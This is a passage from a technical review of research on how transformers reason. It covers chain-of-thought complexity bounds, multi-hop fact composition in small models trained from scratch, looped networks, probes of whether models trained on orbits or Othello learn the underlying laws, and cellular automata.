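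"Possible" means that suitable weights exist. In Horn inference, for example, the model could write down new conclusions one at a time, like the program described earlier. This can still take many tokens. Peng and colleagues prove that when a single layer has to compose functions repeatedly, the written reasoning must grow at least as fast as the square root of the problem's size. Looped networks can also gain depth by running their layers repeatedly without writing anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) shows that they can do in parallel some work that a chain of thought has to do in sequence.

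A theorem from November 2026 shows that the gain from writing more never runs out. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, write CoT(r(n)) for the problems that transformers can solve with O(r(n)) written steps. They prove that for any reasonable r(n) ≥ n and any ε > 0, however small,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

The symbol ⊊ means that every problem solvable within the smaller budget is also solvable within the larger one, along with some that are not solvable within the smaller. For example, some problems can be solved in about n^1.1 steps but not in about n. For an input of n = 1,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors, those budgets are about 2,000 steps and 1,000 steps.

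The proof starts from what was already known about Turing machines. A transformer with t written steps can do whatever a Turing machine does in time t, and a Turing machine can simulate the transformer in time t³. Since Turing machines can solve more problems with more time, a transformer can solve more problems with t⁹ written steps than with t. To refine this very coarse comparison, Le and colleagues suppose that some small increase in the number of steps lets the transformer solve no new problems. They then pad the input with meaningless symbols, which makes a given number of steps smaller relative to the length of the input, and show that the next small increase would not help either. Repeating this would eventually make t⁹ steps no better than t, which contradicts the earlier result.

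The theorem shows that at least one problem needs the extra steps, but it doesn't identify which deductions need them. It also doesn't apply when the written reasoning grows more slowly than the prompt, such as when a model writes a few lines about a long contract.

### A test on ordinary benchmarks

If serial depth limits what a forward pass can compute, written reasoning should help most on questions with many dependent steps. In August 2026 Kurtulush reported testing this on three models from 2024, Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, none of which reasons before answering unless told to. Each model answered 800 questions from each of four benchmarks twice, first directly, in at most 32 tokens (64 for one benchmark), and then with up to 2,048 tokens of written reasoning. Kurtulush preregistered the hypotheses, but had already seen one model's scores on two of the benchmarks.

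On the two mathematical benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, written reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points. Qwen-2.5-7B went from 23.1% to 91.1% on GSM8K. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, which mostly test factual knowledge, the gain was between 0 and 4.6 points. Kurtulush had also predicted that written reasoning might lower accuracy on these shallower questions, but it did not. A fifth benchmark, on programming, gave mixed results, including a drop of 28.7 points for Qwen-2.5-7B. This benchmark is a poor test of the idea, because a model told to answer directly could still write 256 tokens of code.

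Comparing questions within one benchmark is more informative. Kurtulush estimated the number of steps in each MATH problem by counting equations. These are the accuracies of Qwen-2.5-32B:

| Estimated steps | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 45.5% | 31.0% | 21.7% | 15.4% |
| Written reasoning | 88.3% | 88.4% | 85.1% | 82.7% |

Accuracy with written reasoning fell by less than 6 points on the longer problems. If those problems were harder in every way, it should have fallen steeply, as it did without written reasoning. Memorised answers also probably don't explain the gap, because written reasoning still added 60 to 65 points when Kurtulush ran the models on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark in which other researchers had changed the names and numbers in GSM8K questions.

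The test supports the practical claim that these models need to write out long calculations, but it is weaker support for the theory. Kurtulush labels the mathematical benchmarks "P-complete", but complexity classes apply to problems of unlimited size, and GSM8K questions take two to eight steps. The models that wrote more also did more computation, and Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two effects. The gains on MMLU and ARC-Challenge may be small because starting scores were already high (82% to 95% on ARC-Challenge) or because some questions appeared in the models' training data.

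### Chaining rules that are only mostly right

So far the rules have been certain, and the only question has been whether the network can perform enough steps. But rules learned from data usually have exceptions, so combining them can produce wrong answers even when the network has unlimited steps. *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (Valiant, 2026) gives the example of asking whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine. Neither people nor models learn from examples of Greek philosophers owning coffee machines, so both presumably answer by chaining rules they learned separately.

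Valiant's theory of robust logic describes when learned rules can be chained safely. The reasoner keeps a "scene", a list of the things under consideration and the relations between them. Each learned rule is an approximate equivalence, so it has to predict with high probability both when a relation holds and when it doesn't, which is more demanding than an ordinary "if, then" rule. Applying a rule adds its conclusion to the scene, which the next rule then uses. If two rules are each 90% accurate, the chained conclusion should be at least about 80% accurate, because it can be wrong only where at least one of the rules is wrong. This guarantee weakens as the chain gets longer.

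The guarantee also requires the rules to stay accurate on scenes that earlier rules have updated. Suppose a model learns from observations in gardens that birds fly, which is right 99% of the time there. It also learns to recognise birds by their feathers and beaks. When it applies both rules to animals on the Antarctic ice, it correctly identifies penguins as birds, then wrongly predicts that they fly. Both rules were accurate on the cases the model learned them from, but the penguins come from a different distribution.

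Valiant writes that no comparable guarantee is known for current language models, which chain directly on pieces of text. He proposes adding tokens to the text that make the relations explicit, so that a network could learn rules of the required kind and pass their conclusions from one forward pass to the next. This has not been tested in a large model. He also leaves open whether a network could learn to apply one rule in its lower layers and another in its upper layers, as it would in latent reasoning over two learned rules.

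A rule can also be accurate on average and wrong in exactly the case that a deduction requires. György and colleagues give an example with two m-digit binary numbers. One rule outputs "yes" if the left number is greater than or equal to the right one, and another outputs "yes" only if it is strictly greater. The two rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens in one of every 2ᵐ random pairs on average. With 50 digits, a learner would need about 10¹⁵ random examples to find out which rule is correct. A learner that picked the wrong one would pass any ordinary test, then fail whenever a deduction depended on comparing two equal numbers, such as a payment that exactly meets a minimum.

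Drawing examples at random makes this hard, even though both rules are simple, "yes" and "no" are about equally common, and every possible pair can turn up in training. György and colleagues prove that for one standard type of learner, a well-chosen set of at most 4m + 2 examples is enough to teach either rule exactly for m-digit numbers, or 202 examples for 50 digits. But choosing them requires knowing the correct rule and how the learner works, and György and colleagues expect the same small set to work badly for a neural network. Even so, people who build models can choose much of the training data instead of drawing it at random.

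### What training finds

The results on circuits and written steps concern what some setting of the weights could compute, but training may not find that setting. György and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers were large enough to represent a correct solution to simple logic problems. The transformers scored perfectly on new problems sampled the same way as the training problems, but their accuracy fell to chance on problems sampled differently. In another case they cite, a researcher set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved a logic problem exactly. Further training on correct examples of that problem could destroy the exact solution, because ordinary training rewards the network for predicting those examples confidently, even if that makes it less accurate on rare inputs.

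Written reasoning has the same difficulty. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* reports a 2026 proof by Kraus and colleagues about length generalisation, in which a network learns from short inputs and must succeed on longer ones. Under their assumptions, which include a finite vocabulary and a standard way of marking token positions, any problem a transformer can learn this way lies within TC0, even if the transformer writes out its steps. If TC0 is smaller than P, weights exist that perform Horn inference at any length with written steps, but a network can't learn to do this from short examples under those assumptions.

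More encouragingly, Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer transformer, trained on suitably chosen examples, learns depth-first search, a procedure that follows one branch until it reaches a dead end and then backs up to try another. The trained network also works on graphs it has never seen. This doesn't conflict with the proof by Kraus and colleagues, because Ma and Sojoudi's network has a separate slot for each point in the graph, so the new graphs can't have more points than the network has slots.

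## Small models trained from scratch on facts and their combinations

An ordinary transformer has enough layers to combine two facts in one forward pass, so limited depth doesn't explain why models often fail to do it. To find out what models learn from training, researchers train small networks from scratch on invented facts and combinations of them. Because they write all the data, they can withhold any fact or combination.

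### A hundred thousand invented people

Karmim, Martí and colleagues reported the largest recent experiment of this kind in ordinary English in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (June 2026). They invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a city of work. Each person also had one friend and one enemy among the others. They trained GPT-2 Small, a 2019 design with 124 million weights, on short biographies of everyone. Each biography came in five wordings with the facts in different orders, because earlier work had found that a network may otherwise store a fact without being able to answer questions about it.

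Karmim and colleagues divided the people into two groups of 50,000, always keeping friends and enemies in the same group. For the exposed group, the training text contained both separate facts and combined facts, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". For the held-out group, it contained only separate facts. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of the exposed people, and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the held-out group. The model had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning.

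When the training text contained no combined facts and fine-tuning used only single-fact questions, the model correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions about held-out people but only 1% of two-hop questions. Adding two-hop questions to the fine-tuning raised two-hop accuracy to 8% for the exposed group and left it at 1% for the held-out group.

The nine ways of adding to the training text differ in two respects. The additions can be ordinary sentences or structured records, which list an entity, a relation and a value. They can omit the bridge entity, like the sentence about Marcus, or name it, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford". The table gives two-hop accuracy for all nine.

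| Added to the training text | Exposed people, new questions | Held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| Records of single facts | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences omitting the bridge | 54% | 1% |
| Sentences naming the bridge | 2% | 2% |
| Records omitting the bridge | 71% | 1% |
| Records naming the bridge | 2% | 2% |
| Both kinds of combined record | 69% | 1% |
| Both kinds of combined sentence | 68% | 1% |
| All four kinds of combined text | 76% | 1% |
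| All four, plus records of single facts | 71% | 1% |

A model of the same size with a more modern, Llama-style design scored at most 78% for exposed people and at most 2% for the others.

Forgetting explains little of this. The added text did reduce the model's recall of the biographies in most conditions, and single-fact accuracy for held-out people ranged from 97% to 37%. But when Karmim and colleagues counted only two-hop questions for which the model recalled both component facts correctly, it still got none right for held-out people in any of the nine conditions, a compositionality gap of 100%.

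They conclude that a model can combine facts about a person without writing out its reasoning only if its training text included combined facts about that person. They think these combined facts teach the model associations specific to each person, not a general method of combining facts.

Even the 76% is weak evidence that the model combined anything. The combined text seems to have covered all the exposed people, including the quarter used for testing. If so, the training text already stated that Marcus's friend was born in Ashford, and the model only had to recall this when asked. Text that named Delia Crane was no help by itself, perhaps because the model could learn to predict "Ashford" from her name alone. Accuracy on three-hop questions, which no training sentence answered, stayed at 1% or 2% even for exposed people. In the best condition, accuracy was also lower on questions where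 the model had learned both component facts (60%) than on all questions (76%), though it should have been higher if the model was combining them.

Karmim and colleagues acknowledge that their world is synthetic and has only two relations between people, that they tried one mixture of text per condition, and that they did not test other training methods, such as reinforcement learning. Without the added text, larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 774 million weights, failed on held-out people in the same way.

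### Earlier experiments

The biographies follow a method that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li introduced in 2023. Their networks could state a person's birth date when given the name, but failed almost completely at inverse search, finding the name from the date.

A network may also fail to learn a procedure that its weights could represent, as with the simple logic problems described earlier. Honghua Zhang and others identified one reason in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022). They gave BERT, an early transformer, all the facts and rules in the input, and it learned to rely on statistical cues. For example, a problem with more rules is more likely to have the answer "true", because more rules allow more conclusions. A network can use that pattern to guess the answer without applying any of the rules.

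Boshi Wang and colleagues (2024) found that very long training can sometimes get past this stage. They trained a transformer on facts about arbitrary symbols and continued long after it had memorised the training data. Eventually it began to answer new two-hop questions correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking. But this worked only for facts that had appeared in other combined examples. The network never learned to combine facts with each other if they had appeared in training only on their own.

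The same kind of network did succeed with isolated facts when the task was comparison, such as deciding which of two people is older. Wang and colleagues attributed the difference to the order in which the network looks up the facts. In a comparison, it can look up both ages at the same time, in its lower layers. In a two-hop question, it must find the bridge entity before it can look up the second fact, so the second lookup has to happen in the upper layers. Training on an isolated fact does not require the network to store that fact there.

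Yuekun Yao and colleagues (2025) found that models could learn to answer questions with more hops silently, but that the training data required grew exponentially with the number of hops. If each extra hop tripled the data, for example, going from two hops to six would take 81 times as much. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), summarizing this work in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, add that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops, and that teaching short chains before long ones reduces the problem without removing it.

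### Why the second fact causes the trouble

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues examined which of the two facts causes the failure. They used the symbolic world mentioned earlier, which has 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, 5% of them isolated. They trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer and a looped one that runs the same four layers twice.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
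|---|---|---|---|
| Used in combinations | Used in combinations | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Used in combinations | Over 80% | 97% |
| Used in combinations | Isolated | Near 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near 0% | 84% |

The ordinary network failed whenever the second fact was isolated. Suppose the question is where Ann's friend works, and the friend is Ben. By the fifth layer the network has identified Ben, and the upper three layers have to find his workplace. But when the network trains on "Ben works at Acme" by itself, the lower layers find "Acme" and the upper layers only have to pass it to the output. The network therefore learns Ben's workplace in the lower layers, which have already run by the time it identifies Ben in the two-hop question.

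Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by blocking attention in the upper three layers, so that information about the bridge entity could not reach the final position. Two-hop accuracy fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on single facts barely changed. Blocking attention in the lower layers had the opposite effect.

The upper layers then received extra training on the isolated facts. Their input was the internal numbers that normally represent Ben at that depth, rather than the word "Ben". Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially, although the network had still seen no combined examples involving those facts. This is good evidence for the diagnosis, because the repair changed only the part thought to be at fault.

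### Running the same layers again

Looping is a more general fix. If the network uses the same layers for both lookups, a fact learned for one is available for the other. The looped column in the table shows a large gain, but its last figure is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report 84% in their main results and about 60% in an appendix. With a Llama-style design, the figure was 54%.

Kohli and colleagues found the same contrast in a world of the same size, using looped networks they call recurrent-depth transformers. Neither a four-layer network run once nor an ordinary eight-layer network ever learned to combine isolated facts. The four-layer network made progress when its layers ran twice, and did so sooner when they ran four times. The looped network memorised its training data after about 100 training passes, learned to combine the other facts, and only then, after as many as 10,000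 passes, began to combine the isolated ones.

Looping also let the networks handle longer chains than they had trained on. One network ran its layers eight times in training and learned to answer questions of up to 16 hops. With more repetitions at test time, it could answer questions of up to 24 hops, but too many repetitions made its answers worse.

Results had seemed far more impressive in an earlier version of this test, where networks trained on up to 40 hops still did well at 80. Kohli and colleagues examined the inner workings of one network and found that it mostly used the last few relations in the question. In a randomly generated world, many starting points lead to the same place after a long chain, so the last few relations nearly determine the answer. This shortcut stopped working when they rebuilt the world so that no relation led from two different entities to the same target.

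### People the network has never seen in a combination

These successes do not yet resolve the failure Karmim and colleagues found, because the looped networks were given an easier test. Each entity had 20 facts, and on average only one of them was left out of the training combinations. The network had therefore usually seen the same entity in many other combinations, whereas the people Karmim and colleagues held out had never appeared in any.

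In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the stricter test on a looped network. They built two separate worlds of 500 entities each, with the same 50 relations. The network learned all the single facts in both worlds, but its training included combined examples from only one. It correctly answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about that world and 8.3% of those about the other. The lack of combined examples about the second world's entities may not be the only reason for the low scores. Training included about two combined examples per fact in the first world, compared with about seven in Kohli and colleagues' experiment.

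The problem arose after the first lookup. After one pass through the layers, Fu and colleagues could almost always read the correct bridge entity from the network's internal numbers, in both worlds. But those numbers, which the second pass starts from, only weakly resembled the ones the network receives when the same entity's name is given as input. On a scale where 1 means two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated, the similarity was only 0.33 in the first world and 0.27 in the second.

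Fu and colleagues corrected the copy without any further training. Between the two passes, they replaced the internal numbers h at the bridge position with

(1 − α)h + αe

where e is the (rescaled) input code for the entity that the network itself ranked most likely, and α sets how much of it to mix in. With α = 0.1, accuracy in the unfamiliar world rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α at about 0.5, it approached 100% in both worlds. The network had evidently learned everything it needed to answer these questions, but passed the intermediate result on in an unsuitable form. Fu and colleagues then designed a network, DiscoLoop, that does this kind of mixing at every position and learns how much to mix. They report near-perfect accuracy on their synthetic tasks.

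So not every model needs to be trained on combined facts about each person. Karmim and colleagues found a limit of ordinary transformers trained in the usual way, and at least one kind of looped network can overcome it. Nobody has yet reported testing such a network on the invented biographies from their study.

### Changing the training data instead

Two other remedies keep the ordinary transformer and change its training data. Nothing in the usual data makes a network treat "Ben" as an answer and "Ben" as part of a question as the same thing. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) therefore adds examples called identity bridges, in which the input and the correct output are both "Ben". Its training data contain no examples that combine facts.

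With only one kind of first link, such as "friend", this simple addition gave almost perfect accuracy on two-hop questions. Accuracy fell steadily as they increased the number of kinds to nine. Lin and colleagues explain both results with a simplified network of one layer, in which the score for an answer c to the question (a, r₁, r₂) is a sum:

score(c) = W(a, c) + W(r₁, c) + W(r₂, c)

Here a is Ann, r₁ is "friend", r₂ is "workplace", and W(x, c) is how strongly the token x favours the answer c. The two relation terms are the same for everyone, so only W(Ann, Acme) can single out Ann's answer. The identity example makes "Ben" favour "Ben" as well as "Acme". "Ann" also has to favour "Ben". Training tends to find solutions in which similar tokens share a pattern, so "Ann" comes to favour "Acme" too.

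Lin and colleagues call this a shortcut because the network links Ann directly to Acme without first finding Ben. The shortcut works when Ann is linked to only one workplace. If she also has a boss, a neighbour and six other contacts, the network links her to nine workplaces, and the links alone don't show which one the question is about. The accuracy of full transformers declined in much the same way. Stronger penalties on large weights, or smaller starting weights, recovered much of the lost accuracy and brought the network's internal code for "Ann's friend" closer to its code for "Ben".

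*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that two-hop reasoning requires identity examples in a simplified setting. The proof doesn't extend to training in general, because the looped networks learned to combine isolated facts without identity examples, using training examples that combined other facts.

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) also uses combined examples, but changes how the single facts appear. A two-hop question consists of an entity, a first relation and a second relation. A single fact normally has its relation in the second position, but the second fact in a two-hop question has its relation in the third. The paper therefore presents every fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moves its relation into the third position.

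In a small world of 200 entities and 20 relations, this brought an ordinary eight-layer transformer from near zero to full accuracy on combinations of isolated facts. The gain disappeared when Venuto and Venuto applied the new format only to the isolated facts and not to the others. When they removed the combined examples, the network failed on every kind of two-hop question. An adapted version of the identity bridge, used without combined examples, scored zero in their more complicated world.

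This is the clearest evidence that a network with the ordinary architecture can avoid the failure. The same eight layers fail or succeed depending on how the training data present the single facts. Architecture still matters, because looped networks learn to reuse facts from data on which ordinary ones fail. But in a world of 2,000 entities, the network improved without reaching full accuracy in the training time available. Venuto and Venuto also held out facts, not entities, so their remedy has not been put through the stricter test that Fu and colleagues used.

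### From invented worlds to natural text

These experiments show that a network can recall two facts almost perfectly and still be unable to combine them. They don't show how often this happens in large language models, partly because natural text may already contain the remedies. Such text states the same fact in many positions and forms. It also includes much copying and restating, which Lin and colleagues think gives large models something like an identity bridge. Related facts often appear close together too, but Karmim and colleagues leave open whether this can substitute for stating the combined facts explicitly.

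Large models are also trained differently from these small networks, which could make them better or worse at combining facts. Karmim and colleagues made about 650 training passes over their 60 million tokens of plain biographies, and grokking took thousands of passes in some of the other experiments. A large model is usually trained on most of its text only a few times, so it may never reach the late stage at which small networks begin to combine facts. But it also has far more weights and far more varied training examples, and Kohli and colleagues warn against assuming that results from small networks carry over.

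The symbolic worlds are also artificially tidy, because each entity is a single token and every question has the same layout. Zhang and colleagues made the task somewhat more realistic by training looped networks on natural-language questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. When both facts were isolated, accuracy was 66% with the GPT-style design and 62% with the Llama-style one. But these networks, too, were trained from scratch on a narrow set of questions.

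Researchers rarely know which facts are isolated in a large model's training data. A well-known person's friends, employers and birthplace may appear together in thousands of documents, while an obscure person's may never appear together. The experiments on small models suggest that a large model would be less reliable at silently combining facts about the obscure person, but they can't show by how much. Fine-tuning a large model on invented facts makes this easier to study because researchers know where those facts appeared.

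## Models trained on data that a law or a game produced

The facts in the previous experiments were arbitrary, so learning one person's workplace revealed nothing about anyone else's. Planetary positions are different because a single law produces all of them. A network that predicts them well may have found that law, or it may have found some other pattern that fits orbits and nothing else. Kepler's ellipses, for example, predicted where planets would be but did not give the forces on them. Newton's law of gravitation does:

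F = G m₁m₂/r²

Here F is the force between a planet and its star, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Together with Newton's laws of motion, this law implies Kepler's ellipses, among many other consequences.

### The inductive bias probe

A network that outputs only positions can't be queried about forces. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore train such a network briefly on a new task and examine how it extrapolates. Many functions fit any small set of examples, so a learner's predictions beyond them reflect its inductive bias, the way it tends to extrapolate from limited data.

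The method relies on the idea of a state, the information that determines what can happen next. In the board game Othello the state is the arrangement of discs, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same one. For a board game, the inductive bias probe works like this:

1. Train a network on sequences of moves to predict the next move.
2. Make up a new task by labelling each board 0 or 1 at random. Two games that reach the same board get the same label.
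3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled games.
4. Record the labels it predicts for other games.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 100 different tasks, starting from the original network each time.

The labels are random, so there is no correct answer for a board outside the examples. Vafa and colleagues therefore measure consistency instead of accuracy. Write φ(x) for the state that sequence x leads to, and m(x) for the fine-tuned network's prediction. The two scores are based on

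P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)) and P(m(x) ≠ m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

The same-state score is high if the network treats two move sequences that lead to the same board alike, and the different-state score is high if it tells different boards apart. Both are needed because a network that always predicts 1 gets a perfect same-state score. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. For orbits, where states are continuous, they compare the network's extrapolations with those of a simple learner given the true state as input.

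### Predicting orbits without finding the force

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in systems outside its training data. For predictions one step ahead, its squared error was about 1/6,000 of the squared error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

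The probe gave a very different result. After being fine-tuned on simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities, the network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict forces. With 1% of the true force vectors in our own solar system as examples, it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and ran symbolic regression on its predictions, which is a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five formulas:

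| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the formulas don't include the distance. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so a cosine of a cosine in its output doesn't mean the network was calculating one. The table is better evidence that the network's predictions followed no simple law. The same software recovered Newton's law for all five samples when the simple learner with the true state made the predictions.

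That comparison is somewhat unfair because the true state includes the planet's mass. The mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier star, so the network could hardly learn it from positions. Vafa and colleagues compensated by including two force readings from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses do affect the paths. The formula for its predictions was F ∝ m₁/exp(r), which is still wrong, so hidden masses don't fully explain the failure.

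Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did mostly poorly in a small test. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and the models had to give the force at the others. In one prompt the force is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ at a distance of 27.0. Multiplying by the squared distance gives about 0.0212, and dividing that by the squared distance at any other position gives the force there, which is about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ at the last position listed. This is easy for anyone who realises that the forces are gravitational, but the prompt didn't include that information. The models may have failed to recognise which law applied, even if they could have stated it.

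### Othello and a walk along a line

The other two tests use worlds with a finite number of states. In the first, an agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions, and can't move past either end. In the second, the sequences are games of Othello. After training, the networks' top predictions were always legal on the line and were legal at least 99% of the time in Othello.

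The table gives probe scores for a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. "Not pretrained" means the network learned only from the 100 labelled examples.

| Network | Line, same state | Line, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, not pretrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
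| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, not pretrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Pretraining on 20 million Othello games barely changed the transformer's same-state score and lowered its different-state score. But it evidently provided useful information about the board that these probe scores don't reflect. When Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to identify which colour had more discs, the pretrained one reached 95.6% accuracy and the one without pretraining only 75.4%.

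The networks also tended to confuse states that allow the same next moves. The pretrained transformer's different-state score was 0.46 for pairs of Othello boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructed boards were often wrong but had the same legal moves as the real ones. This makes sense, because a network can predict a legal move without getting the whole board right.

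This can't fully explain the result for the walk along the line. Positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same three moves, but a network that always treated them as the same position would soon predict an illegal move. A transformer can avoid this error by recounting the moves from the beginning each time. An LSTM has to keep the position in its memory, which may be why it did better on this test.

### Whether fine-tuning erased the law

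Fine-tuning changes the network under test, so a poor score might mean that the fine-tuning damaged something the network had learned. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, make this objection and support it with a replication of the orbit experiment. They left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its internal numbers. They then compared several ways of predicting the force, using 50 test sets outside the range of the training data:

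| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Full fine-tuning made the planet's speed and its distance from the star harder to read from the network, but had no such effect on mass. Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, whereas the original training data covered a wide range.

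This is good evidence that fine-tuning can hide information a network contains, but weaker evidence that the network had Newton's law. A correlation of 0.91 accounts for about 83% of the variation, and the extracted formula contains the correct 1/r² term plus a messy remainder. The linear probe also learned from examples of the true force, so, like the probe for medical hazards described earlier, it doesn't show that the network used the information. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network uses the law when it learns a new task.

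Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested several networks on a simulated supernova, and all of them predicted it badly. Linear probes for the supernova's energy reached correlations of about 0.2 at most, but full fine-tuning reached 0.71, presumably because it taught the network the task during the test.

Varying the amount of fine-tuning is one way to tell whether a network never learned the law or was poorly fine-tuned. If fine-tuning is the problem, the scores should be better after a few steps than after many. Vafa and colleagues tried this with Othello. Between ten and 500 steps, the transformer's same-state score fell from 0.78 to 0.71, while its different-state score rose from 0.59 to 0.63. These small, mixed changes give little support to the idea that fine-tuning erased what the transformer had learned about the board, though the orbit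 network might behave differently.

It would help more to train a control network on forces as well as positions, confirm that it predicts both, and then run the same probe on it. If the control network failed too, the probe would not be a valid test of whether a network has the law. The simple learner with the true state shows only that the examples contain enough information, not that fine-tuning a transformer would preserve what it had learned. Researchers could also give the linear probe and the fine-tuned network exactly the same examples of forces, since a narrow set might skew the results of both.

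### Getting the force into a transformer

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the original network lacked Newton's law and look for the cause. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each a separate token. Before training, the input codes for neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for distant ones, so the network has to learn which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network's codes and found that the best linear readout accounted for only about 86% of the variation in position. A circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Without precise positions, a network will have trouble calculating the 1/r² term in Newton's law.

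They studied the problem in a simpler task, predicting points on a sine wave, and found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where R² is the share of variation that the readout accounts for, V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Halving the number of bins reduces the unexplained share by about 60%, and doubling the data reduces it by about 55%. The formula comes from small networks, and the benefit of extra data shrank at larger scales.

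Using the coordinates themselves as inputs avoids the problem, but small errors then build up as the network feeds its predictions back in, and planets end up falling into the sun or flying away. Liu and colleagues corrected this by adding random noise to past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs. The networks now predicted orbits well, but what a linear probe found inside them depended on how many past positions they could use:

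| Positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the network with two positions Newtonian and the one with 100 Keplerian. They chose two because Newton's law is a second-order differential equation, which means that, over a short time step Δt, the next position depends only on the last two:

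r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + (Δt)² a(t)

Here r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the mass. Any model that predicts accurately from two positions has to calculate the last term in some form, so the force's appearance is not very surprising. Restricting the network to two positions builds in part of the answer. All the stars also had the same mass, so the force per unit of planet mass depended only on distance, which made the data simpler than in the original experiment.

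These results narrow Vafa and colleagues' finding but don't overturn it. Their transformer's failure to represent gravitational force depended partly on how they represented positions, so it doesn't show that transformers in general can't represent it. But Liu and colleagues' linear probes, unlike the inductive bias probe, don't test whether the Newtonian network would use the force in a new task. Their Keplerian network also supports the more general claim that a model can predict accurately without learning the underlying law. It predicted better than the Newtonian network over long stretches, so training for accuracy alone would favour fitting ellipses over computing forces.

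### Inferring a rule and running it forward

Cellular automata allow a test without fine-tuning. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each 0 or 1. All the cells update at once by a rule that depends only on nearby cells. Researchers can give a network several states produced by a rule absent from its training data and have it predict the next state.

Suppose eight cells form a ring, so that the last is next to the first, and a network sees the states at times 0, 1 and 2:

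| Time | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |

A cell becomes 1 exactly when its two neighbours differ. Anyone who has worked this out can fill in time 3 by checking each cell's neighbours at time 2. The fourth cell, for example, has a 0 on each side, so it stays 0. Time 4 is harder to get directly from time 2. The fourth cell is 0 at time 4 because its neighbours are both 1 at time 3, but they are both 0 at time 2. Someone who applies the rule only once will get the first cell wrong, because it is 1 at time 3 and 0 at time 4.

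Unlike most rules, this one has a two-step shortcut, because a cell is 1 after two steps exactly when the cells two places to its left and right differed at the start.

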